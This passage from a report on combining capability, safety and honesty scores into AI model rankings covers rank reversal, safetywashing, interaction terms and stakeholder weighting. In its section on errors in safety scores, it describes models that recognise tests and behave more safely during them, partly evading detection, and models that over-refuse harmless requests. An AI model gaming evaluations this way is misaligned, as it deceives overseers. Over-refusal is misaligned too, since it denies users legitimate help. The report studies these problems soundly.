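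Majority voting between criteria meets the last three conditions but can produce circular rankings. Averaging ranks never produces circular rankings but violates independence. A weighted vote with the software firm's weights violates the final condition, because capability would decide the order of every pair of models.

A weighted sum on fixed scales escapes in a different way, because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The difference between two models' totals is

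V(P) − V(Q) = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(P) − vᵢ(Q))

and no other model appears in it. The sizes can change the result even when the order on every criterion stays the same. If Q's safeguards score fell from 80 to 59, Q would still lead R on safeguards, by 59 to 58. Each criterion would rank the three models exactly as before. But the agency's total for Q would fall from 74 to 65.6, and R would win with 67.6. A method based on ranks would still put Q first and miss the loss of 21 points.

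To use the size of score differences, a person must judge how many safeguards points a capability point is worth, and the scores must be good enough to support that judgement. A result such as Anthropic's "low" risk of catastrophic harm can be ranked against other results, but the size of the difference between them isn't obvious. Adding a model can still reorder the others if an analyst rescales the scores to the models present, because the size of every difference then depends on the best and worst models in the table.

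### Circles and reversals in a real benchmark

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on 57 academic subjects. They used results for 22 models, all since superseded. Besides accuracy, the benchmark records how long a model takes and how long its answers are.

On formal logic, three models formed a circle.

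| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Majority voting cannot rank the three models because their wins form a circle. The researchers found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They tried every set of three measures out of six and counted a subject if any set produced a circle, so the count shows that circles are easy to find but doesn't show that most comparisons contain one.

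Averaging ranks avoids circular rankings, so the team tested whether adding a model could reorder the others. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models, averaged their ranks on accuracy, time and length, and added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one addition changed the order of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

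Many leaderboards use a mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tests. This has the same weakness as average ranks. A model ranked r out of n on a test beats (n − r)/(n − 1) of its rivals, so if there are no ties or missing scores, win rates and average ranks always put the models in the same order.

### When criteria agree enough

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real criteria produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns, each of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, though the first two do so only when the number of criteria is odd.

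- *Single-peaked:* the models can stand in a line so that each criterion has one best model and its ranking falls steadily on either side. P, R and Q fit in that order, because capability is best at P's end and the other two criteria are best at Q's.
- *Group-separable:* any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each criterion puts one whole group above the other, though criteria can differ on which group that is.
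- *Distance-restricted:* no two criteria disagree about the order of more than one pair of models.

When one of these holds, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Adding a model cannot reverse the vote between two existing ones, because that vote compares only those two. The new model could still break the pattern and create a cycle, so an assessor would have to repeat the test.

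The researchers checked 83 sets of models against 42 sets of measures. The results depended heavily on how different the measures were. These are the figures for sets of three measures.

| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No circles under majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
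| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The three accuracy measures are nearly the same test, differing mainly in how strictly they treat an answer's format, so it is not surprising that they agree, and combining them doesn't require an elaborate method. The bottom row is closer to the kind of choice the agency faces, and majority voting failed there almost one time in five. In OpenML, another collection, the criteria were accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only four of its 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, although majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40.

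Majority voting might work well on safety and capability if models mostly lie on a line from capable but loosely guarded to cautious but less capable, as P, R and Q do. But circles in the majority vote are likely if honesty, resistance to misuse and capability rank the models in very different orders. These experiments cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because none of their measures concerned safety.

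When there is a circle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. One did on 61 of the 80 OpenML datasets, including the 40 with a full ranking. If none does, an assessor can publish the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it, and let readers choose from the group according to their priorities. This group resembles an ELECTRE shortlist but has the advantage that it always exists, although it may include every model.

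Majority voting still ignores the size of a difference, even when it ranks models consistently. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 beat another on two of three measures. It was 0.07 seconds faster and its answers were 0.03 bytes shorter on average, but it was 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Few people would accept that loss of accuracy for such small gains.

The three patterns also don't stop a new model from reordering the others under average ranks. With the agency's weights, the weighted average ranks are 1.8 for Q, 2.0 for R and 2.2 for P. If U joins, P and Q tie at 2.2 and R is behind them at 2.4. Adding a second model much like U would put P first. These models are group-separable throughout, and a weighted majority vote still ranks Q above R and R above P. A developer could therefore change the order under average ranks by releasing many variants of one product.

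An earlier study by Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024), *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*, used Arrow's theorem to analyse benchmarks that combine many tasks, treating the tasks as voters. They found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more the overall ranking moved in response to changes that should not matter. Gordienko's team emphasised cases in which ranking works, but their results are consistent with this finding. Criteria that rank models similarly are easy to combine but add little information. Scoring safety as well as capability is useful because models can rank differently on the two, but those differences also make a ranking based on positions less stable.

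### Which scorecards are exposed

The agency's example shows how much the ranking depends on the method. All the methods below use the same weights and scores, and start with the order Q, R, P.

| Method | Order after adding T | Order after adding U |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum on fixed scales | Q, R, P | Q, R, P |
| Weighted sum, rescaled to the models present | P, Q, R | P, Q, R |
| Average rank or mean win rate | Q, R, P | P and Q tied, then R |
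| PROMETHEE II | Q, R, P | Q, P, R |
| Classic AHP scaling | Q, R, P | Q, R, P |

T is last on every criterion, so adding it doesn't change the other models' average ranks. Adding U does, because U comes between P and R on capability. Neither addition reorders the other models under classic AHP, but Belton and Gear's example proves that adding a copy of an existing option can.

Adding a model can reorder the others in published AI scorecards that rank by mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues say that HELM, the Stanford framework behind the MMLU results, uses this rule. They also name MTEB, a benchmark for text-embedding models, which uses the Borda score, another way of adding up ranks. The PROMETHEE II rankings that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues produced for embedding models can change in the same way, although a model that stayed near the top under all 15 of their schemes is unlikely to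 owe its place to one rival. A statement such as the Center for AI Safety's that Claude Opus 4.5 "averaged second place" can also become untrue when somebody releases a new model, even if Opus and its old rivals keep the same scores.

Adding a model cannot reorder the others on scorecards that average scores on fixed scales. These include HELM Safety, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, SaferAI's scorecard and the Intelligence Index, which uses a fixed Elo range and frozen ratings. On other HELM leaderboards, adding a model can reorder the others. Gray Swan reports separate results without a total, so it has no overall ranking to reorder.

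Adding a company may change how human graders score the others, even when the formula does not. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index averages letter grades, so adding a tenth company would not by itself change the other nine averages. But a reviewer who had just read a very poor submission might mark the next one more generously. The same could happen to the seven experts in Aksoy's study. Written descriptions of what each grade requires reduce this risk, as does having some reviewers grade the companies in a different order.

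A publisher can check for reversals in the formula with very little work:

1. Remove each model in turn, recalculate everything, and list any pair of remaining models whose order changes.
2. Add a copy of each leading model, one model that is worst on everything, and one that falls between two leaders on a single criterion. List the changes again.
3. At each new release, compare the order of the older models with the previous edition, using the same scores and weights.

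For 74 models, the first step takes 74 recalculations, which a computer can do in seconds. Outsiders can run them too if the publisher releases the full performance table and the rule for rescaling it. With only the final ranks, they can still compare successive editions, but they may not be able to tell whether two models switched places because another model was added or because models were retested.

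Fixed scales need occasional revision as models improve, and a revision can reorder models just as adding T did. But the publisher chooses when to revise the scales and can announce the change. It can also score the same models on both the old and new scales, so that a buyer whose preferred model has dropped can see whether the model or the scale has changed.

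## Whether safety and capability can be scored independently

Fixed scales stop a third model from changing the comparison between two others, but they don't show whether it makes sense to value capability and safeguards separately and then add the results. A weighted sum gives ten extra safeguards points the same credit in every model, but many people would say that safeguards matter more in a model that could do more harm. Changing the weights doesn't answer this objection, because the new weights would still be the same for every model.

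### Weak safeguards in a capable model

As a toy measure, suppose the risk of misuse is

risk = capability × (1 − safeguards)

with both scores divided by 100. Capability stands for how much harm someone could do with the model's help, and the second factor for the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. P's risk is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, R's is 0.33 and Q's is 0.14.

Raising the safeguards score from 40 to 80 lowers risk by 0.36 for a model with a capability score of 90, but by only 0.08 for a model with a capability score of 20. The public agency's weighted sum rises by 16 points in both cases.

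This can distort a ranking. Suppose a weak model, W, scores 20 for capability and matches P on safeguards (40) and honesty (60). Under the safety regulator's weights, W totals 44 and P totals 51, because capability raises the score even there. But W's toy risk is 0.12, less than a quarter of P's and slightly below Q's, so a regulator concerned only with misuse would rank W as the least dangerous of the four models.

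The formula is invented, but AI developers act as if something like it were true. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The capability thresholds that METR found in companies' safety policies follow the same logic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models in 2023 could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with under a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need ten or more years of experience. If a safeguard missed half of all harmful cyber requests, those misses would have mattered much less in 2023 than in 2025.

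### Which condition fails

The toy formula violates difference independence, one of the two conditions for a weighted sum, because the value of better safeguards depends on capability. A weighted total therefore can't show how much safer one model is than another.

The order of the models might still come out right. Raising safeguards from 40 to 80 cuts the toy risk to a third at any level of capability, so someone who cared only about this risk could add logarithms:

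log(risk) = log(capability) + log(1 − safeguards)

The right-hand side has one term for each criterion and ranks models in the same order as the product. A weighted sum can therefore handle this case with suitable curves, as long as capability counts against a model.

Most stakeholders also want the benefits of capability, and then no choice of curves is enough. Suppose the agency credits a model with half its capability score for usefulness and subtracts the risk. With c for capability and s for safeguards, both divided by 100, this gives

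0.5c − c(1 − s) = c(s − 0.5)

Extra capability makes the model better when its safeguards score above 50 and worse when they score below 50, because below 50 each extra point of capability adds more risk than usefulness.

If the score also includes honesty, with each honesty point worth 0.002, the number of capability points that offset one honesty point depends on the safeguards score that the two models share.

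| Safeguards score of both models | Value to the agency of one more capability point |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 honesty points |
| 60 | 0.5 honesty points |
| 40 | −0.5 honesty points |

In the last row, the agency would give up half an honesty point to avoid the extra capability. Because the rate at which it trades honesty for capability changes with the safeguards score, preferential independence fails too, and no additive formula can represent these preferences.

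### An index of risk

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform applies the same idea in practice. For cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, it gives a model one score for capability and one for safety, and combines them into a Risk Index. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports the platform's results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. This would count as progress in a weighted sum. If a model's capability rose from 50 to 80 while its safeguards stayed at 60, the agency's total would rise by 12 points, but the toy risk would also rise, from 0.20 to 0.32. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index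 on record had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

The platform also reverses the usual Pareto frontier. A model is on the "risk frontier" if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score, so being on it is a warning. Most of the models on it were reasoning models. P, Q and R are all Pareto-efficient in the usual sense, but only P would be on the risk frontier, because it is more capable and less well guarded than the other two. This method needs no weights, and it draws attention to high capability combined with low safety, which a good total score can conceal.

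Later results support scoring the domains separately. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. An average of the two could have shown a modest improvement. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so comparing the new figures with the old requires knowing how much of the rise came from changes in scoring.

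### Counting capability twice

A weighted sum can also go wrong when two separately weighted columns measure much the same thing. Suppose the agency fills its safeguards column with a test of how well a model recognises ethical problems, and scores rise by 0.8 points for every capability point. P then gets 92, R about 83 and Q 76.

With the agency's usual weights, P now ranks first with 84.8, ahead of R with 77.7 and Q with 72.4. On the original scores, Q ranked first with 74, and P had 64. The agency still gives "safety" a weight of 0.4, but a 10-point gain in capability now adds 4 points through the capability column and 3.2 through the safety column, so capability has an effective weight of 0.72.

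Two correlated criteria can both be scored without double counting if each measures something the stakeholder values separately. A house buyer may want both space and bathrooms, even though large houses tend to have more bathrooms. But a hospital that wants correct answers may not care whether they come from knowledge or from honesty, in which case it should count correctness only once.

Capability tests overlap heavily. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten common benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. If an index weighted those ten tests and one safety test equally, safety would count for one eleventh of the score, and a single general ability would account for most of the rest.

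### Which safety tests track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this overlap in popular safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. They standardised 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, then found the combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a general capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

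| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting known tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
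| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics or truth tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often did not. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability.

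Whether a safety score tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on what it tests. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, two common measures of it, the Brier score and calibration error, had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20. The Brier score mixes calibration with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and calibration error leaves that term out. The Center for AI Safety, where many of the researchers worked, later included miscalibration and MACHIAVELLI in its Risk Index.

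All 26 models are long superseded, and they ranged from very small to fairly large. Such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations, so a test that tracked capability across all of them might still distinguish two leading models by something other than capability. A high correlation is a reason to check what a column measures before giving it a weight.

Later studies suggest that safe behaviour is only loosely related to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models took harmful actions as agents and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had counted the same site, under its earlier name, as a safety benchmark because they classed it as a test of alignment.

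*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from safety tests for AI agents, run on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge exams had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Adding newer models changed the last two correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is settled. A model's developer seemed to matter more. After adjustment for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test.

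The study also shows that an apparent trade-off in a small table can be due to chance. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. P, Q and R follow a neat pattern because they are invented examples designed to do so.

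Combining safety tests into a single column is difficult because the tests often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models similarly, while safety tests with the same label did not. Safety tests can disagree without being bad, since "safety" can cover several qualities. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found three such qualities in eight benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. The first two were almost unrelated. A single underlying "safety ability" explained 47% of the variation, while the three qualities together explained 77%.

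### When a skill is also a hazard

The WMDP correlations are strongly negative largely because the benchmark counts knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity against a model. A vaccine laboratory might pay extra for a model that knows biology. A security firm wants a model that can find software vulnerabilities, while a regulator worries about who else will use that model.

Before anyone chooses weights, multi-criteria scoring assumes that everyone agrees which direction is better on each criterion. Hacking skill breaks that assumption. If two models differ only in hacking skill, the more skilled one dominates for a security firm and the less skilled one dominates for a regulator, so the firm and the regulator can't agree on which model to remove as dominated.

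Counting the skill in both columns is worse. If greater skill in biology raises the capability score and lowers the safety score by the same amount, the two effects cancel under the agency's equal weights. The agency's total then stays the same, even though both the laboratory and the regulator care about the change.

An assessor can publish a plain measurement of the skill and let each stakeholder decide whether it counts for or against the model. A separate column should show how much of the skill an ordinary user can access despite the safeguards, because a regulator may accept an expert model that reliably refuses dangerous requests.

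### Errors in the safety scores

Some safety scores reward excessive caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, and those that did better on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. On R-Judge, a test of whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this was higher than the scores of five of 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. An assessor should therefore report mistakes caused by too much caution as well as those caused by too little.

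Models that recognise tests and behave more safely during them cause a different error. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, their safety scores will be more inflated, making capability look less dangerous than it is. Statistical checks can catch crude cases. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave cautiously on selected test questions, a check for unusual answer patterns detected at least 80% of these models, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary ones. A model that hid its behaviour more skilfully might not leave such a pattern.

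### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is an interaction term, which lets the value of one criterion depend on another. If the software firm subtracted ten times the toy risk from its weighted totals, P would still win, but its lead over Q would shrink from 5 points to 1. With a multiplier above 12.5, Q would win.

The firm would no longer have a single exchange rate of 3.5 safeguards points per capability point. With a multiplier of ten, the rate is about 2.2 near P's scores and 2.5 near Q's, so a published report would need to include an explanation of why it varies. With the seven areas in Anthropic's system card, 21 pairs of criteria could interact, and few stakeholders could give sensible answers about all of them.

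A purely multiplicative model needs fewer numbers, but its results depend on where each scale starts. In the toy example, P's risk is 3.9 times Q's with capability measured from zero. If capability below 60 is harmless, the analyst should measure from 60 instead, which makes P's risk nine times Q's. Benchmarks rarely have a zero that corresponds to zero harm.

Risk-specific criteria avoid some of this guesswork by measuring an outcome, such as whether an attacker gets working instructions for a particular attack. They also make the table longer and add more weights to set. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends sound probabilistic measures and established methods of risk management. Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks across nine areas of risk. Gray Swan's figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a safeguard breaks,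 but a break is worse in a model with more knowledge of chemistry.

Analysts need to know whether a safety measure already includes capability before they multiply it by a capability score. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in Wang's study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on a science exam. Multiplying AgentHarm results by capability would count capability twice.

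Another fix is to remove the part of a safety score that can be predicted from capability. An analyst fits a line that predicts safeguards scores from capability scores, then keeps each model's distance from that line. Three models are far too few for this, but as an illustration, P ends up 1.2 points above the line, Q 1.5 points above and R 2.7 points below.

P now looks almost as safe as Q, although its safeguards score is half of Q's. The adjusted figure measures how well guarded a model is compared with others of similar capability, which may help someone judge how much effort a developer has made. But a regulator who used it as a safety score would hide the trade-off between P and Q. Adding a model also moves the line, so this adjustment can bring back rank reversal.

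The capability score may also measure more than capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the statistical method Ren and colleagues used doesn't account for quirks of individual tests, such as unusual formatting, so some of what an analyst subtracts as "capability" might be skill at following a format.

Choosing better tests at the start loses less information. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and also compares models of different sizes. A score for cooperating with misuse changed a lot in the first comparison and only slightly in the second, as a safety measure should. A score for how realistic a test scenario seemed did the opposite. An assessor can run both comparisons on each proposed safety measure and drop those that change mostly with model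 size.

For most published assessments, these checks and a short rule are better than an elaborate formula. The threshold that required a safeguards score of at least 60 from any model scoring 85 or more for capability already makes the two criteria interact. It is crude but easy to understand.

### When a weighted sum is close enough

Interactions matter less when the models are similar. Among P, Q and R, capability runs only from 70 to 90, and over that range raising safeguards from 40 to 80 removes between 0.28 and 0.36 of toy risk. A straight-line formula comes close:

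risk ≈ 0.48 + 0.4c − 0.8s

The weighted sum gives 0.52 for P, 0.33 for R and 0.12 for Q, all within 0.02 of the toy formula's risk. For W it gives 0.24, twice the formula's figure. So even if the toy formula were exactly true, a weighted sum could serve a buyer comparing this year's leading models, provided the weight on capability accounted for the risk that capability adds. The same weights would work poorly for a table that mixed leading models with small ones or covered several years.

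To test whether real preferences meet this condition, an analyst can ask the agency how many honesty points it would give up to raise safeguards from 40 to 80, first for a model with a capability score of 70 and then for one with 90. The simple formula is adequate if the two answers differ by less than the agency's own uncertainty, but not if the second answer is twice the first.

Data on harm are harder to get. A useful experiment would compare two models far apart in capability, each with strong safeguards and with weak ones. The same testers would attempt the same harmful tasks with all four versions. In the toy example, better safeguards prevent 0.36 of harm from the more capable model and 0.08 from the less capable one, a difference of 0.28. A measured difference near zero would support adding the safety and capability scores.

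Anthropic already offers individual models with two levels of protection, so part of what such a test needs exists. Records of real misuse would be better, but they would have to include both failed and successful attempts, and developers hold most of those records.

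## Combining the judgements of several stakeholders

The software firm, the public agency and the safety regulator can each get their own ranking from the same performance table. But sometimes stakeholders need a shared answer, for example when a ministry buys a single model for several departments. They then have to decide whose weights count and whether to merge the weights at all.

An assessor can publish a separate ranking for each stakeholder, publish one ranking based on their average weights, or combine their rankings with a voting rule.

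### An average that hides the firm

The three stakeholders' weights average 0.4 for capability, 0.4 for safeguards and 0.2 for honesty, which are also the agency's weights. The published ranking is therefore Q, R, P, the reverse of the firm's own ranking, but it doesn't show this disagreement. It would be the same if all three had agreed with the agency, or if the agency had not taken part, because the firm's and the regulator's weights alone have the same average.

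With one ranking per stakeholder, the disagreement is easy to see. This table shows how many points each model falls below each stakeholder's favourite.

| Stakeholder | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 0 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Public agency | 10 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Safety regulator | 25 | 0 | 14.1 |

Q scores 5 points lower than P for the firm, while P scores 25 points lower than Q for the regulator. Calling Q a fair joint choice for that reason assumes that a point means as much to the firm as to the regulator. Averaging the weights relies on the same assumption. The weights don't support it, since each set adds up to 1 only because the analyst scaled it that way.

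Merging the rankings avoids the assumption by ignoring how strongly each stakeholder prefers one model to the other. Q beats P by two votes to one. If a second firm with the same weights replaced the agency, P would win by two to one, but the averaged weights would still favour Q by 5 points, because the regulator's strong preference would outweigh the two firms' mild ones. Which method to choose depends on whether strength of preference should count and whether anyone can measure it across organisations.

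### Group AHP

Groups that use the analytic hierarchy process can combine their members' comparisons and then calculate one set of weights, or calculate each member's weights separately and then combine them.

Analysts combine comparisons using the geometric mean, which *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) recommends over the ordinary average. Suppose the firm considers capability 3.5 times as important as safeguards, the agency considers them equally important, and the regulator considers capability one sixth as important. The ordinary average of these answers makes capability 1.56 times as important as safeguards, but if the analyst asks the question the other way round, the average makes safeguards 2.43 times as important as capability. The geometric mean makes capability 0.84 times as important as safeguards,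 and asking the other way round gives the reciprocal, 1.20.

The group's weights are then about 0.36 for capability, 0.43 for safeguards and 0.21 for honesty. The geometric mean of the finished weights gives the same result here, while their ordinary average again gives the agency's weights.

*My part is bigger than yours* (2024) reports that specialists recommend combining comparisons when the experts have already agreed on a common framework. Others prefer to combine finished weights because, with the eigenvector method, this satisfies the Pareto principle: if every member gives one criterion more weight than another, so does the group. Combining comparisons can violate this principle. The firm and the regulator have different jobs and no common framework, so combining their finished weights makes more sense.

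Neither version shows disagreement unless the analyst publishes the individual answers. The consistency ratio can make disagreement harder to notice. Suppose two officials both say that capability is as important as safeguards and as important as honesty, but one says that safeguards are six times as important as honesty and the other says the reverse. Each has a consistency ratio of 0.32, far above Saaty's limit of 0.1, but their combined answers are perfectly consistent and give all three criteria equal weight.

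Some researchers have tried to preserve the differences between people's judgements. *Transforming AHP Group Decisions into Fuzzy Priorities* takes the weights from a survey of experts on the sustainability of palm oil and turns them into fuzzy numbers. These describe a range of values instead of a single average, so they show how far apart the experts are. *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024) sorts people's comparisons into groups with similar views, which can show whether they form two opposing camps.

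A group may also weight its members unequally, and Expert Choice (2019), which sells AHP software, explains how. Counting the firm twice would raise the importance of capability relative to safeguards from 0.84 to 1.2. Somebody has to choose the members' weights, because pairwise comparisons of the criteria don't determine them.

### Keeping the stakeholders apart

The Belgian transport researcher Cathy Macharis developed multi-actor multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA), in which each stakeholder group chooses its own criteria and weights. The analyst evaluates every option from each group's point of view and presents the results side by side, which makes it easy to spot an option that one group strongly favours and another strongly opposes. Researchers have applied the method to the Oosterweel link, a long-disputed motorway project in Antwerp.

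For AI models, the firm could add price and speed to its criteria without asking the regulator to weigh them. But when two groups use different criteria, it is harder to tell whether they disagree about values or are looking at different things. Someone also has to decide which groups to invite.

The economist Giuseppe Munda objects more fundamentally to collecting weights from stakeholders. In *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation (SMCE)* (2003), he argues that weighting criteria in a public decision amounts to weighting groups in society. He doubts that an average of people's weights means anything, expects collecting them to cause conflict, and considers it ethically unacceptable, partly because powerful participants can sway the others. He would instead derive weights from a few clear ethical positions and show the ranking under each. He also wants a method that, like ELECTRE, limits how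 far strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another, so that a criterion with a small weight can still block an option.

Munda's approach uses one table to score the options on the criteria and another to record how each option affects each social group. He used both in Troina, a Sicilian town of 10,000 people where several bodies managed the water supply separately. Keeping this arrangement came almost last on the criteria. It ranked low for some social groups but medium or high for the others, including almost all the powerful ones. The two rankings together explained why a poor arrangement had survived, which an average would have hidden.

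In a teaching example in the *SOCRATES Manual*, by Munda, Azzini and colleagues (2022), the residents, shopkeepers and professionals in a block of flats must choose among five uses for a shared outdoor space. A vegetable garden and orchard ranks first on the criteria, and it stays first in 99.8% of the tests that vary the criteria's weights. When the software varies the weights of the six groups instead, the garden and orchard comes first in only 3% of tests, and parking comes first in 75%. An assessor who tested only the criteria's weights would have called the result robust. The software also draws a tree diagram showing which groups could most easily form a coalition.

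### Vote'n'Rank

*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to rank language models by user preferences, treated criteria as voters and offered eight voting rules.

| Rule | Which model wins |
|---|---|
| Plurality | the one with the most first places |
| Borda | the one with the most points, which fall evenly from first place to last |
| Dowdall | the one with the most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on |
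| Threshold | the one with the fewest last places, with ties broken by the next-lowest places |
| Baldwin | the last one left after repeatedly removing the model with the lowest Borda score |
| Condorcet | the one that beats every other model head to head, if there is one |
| Copeland | the one with the most head-to-head wins minus losses |
| Minimax | the one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest |

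In their case study, an imaginary user weights performance at 0.4 and efficiency and fairness at 0.3 each. The researchers trained seven small language models on GLUE, a set of language tasks. They measured efficiency by power, running time, processor use and carbon emissions, and fairness by how often a model preferred the less stereotyped of two sentences.

They then applied the Borda rule in two ways. The direct version counts all the weighted criteria at once. The two-step version first ranks the models within performance, efficiency and fairness, then combines those three rankings.

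| Model | Rank by average performance | Weighted Borda | Two-step weighted Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| ALBERT | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

DeBERTa performed best but used more computing power than the others and did only moderately well on fairness. DistilBERT, a compressed model, rose from sixth to first under the direct version. The two-step version put ALBERT first with the same weights and rule, so a user's weights alone do not determine the ranking.

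The study shows that preferences can change how models rank, but the researchers invented the preferences. The final ranking also doesn't show how much performance the user gave up for efficiency.

### Leaderboards that let users set the weights

More recent projects let users set the weights. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, so the overall ranking favours developers' requests. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data.

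The researchers built a website where users choose the kinds of prompt that matter to them and can give some kinds extra weight. The site shows each model's results in every chosen category beside the ranking, so users can see what the top model is worse at.

Ten people with experience of AI models tried it in 45-minute sessions. They often used it sensibly. One dismissed a model's 100% win rate in mathematics teaching because it rested on too few votes. Another, choosing a model for mathematics lessons, left out topics too advanced for the students. Two used the extra weighting. Another discounted a weak result "in my head", which leaves no record for a colleague to check.

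The study did not test whether participants chose better models than they would have with an ordinary leaderboard, or whether they would have set the same weights a week later. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims, incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases. People in the earlier experiments failed to adjust their weights to the range of scores, which is another reason for caution.

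Choosing weights carefully can't make up for poor scores either. On mathematics problems where one answer was right and the other wrong, LMArena voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Because LMArena scores models only by votes, it has no separate measure of safeguards for a regulator to weight.

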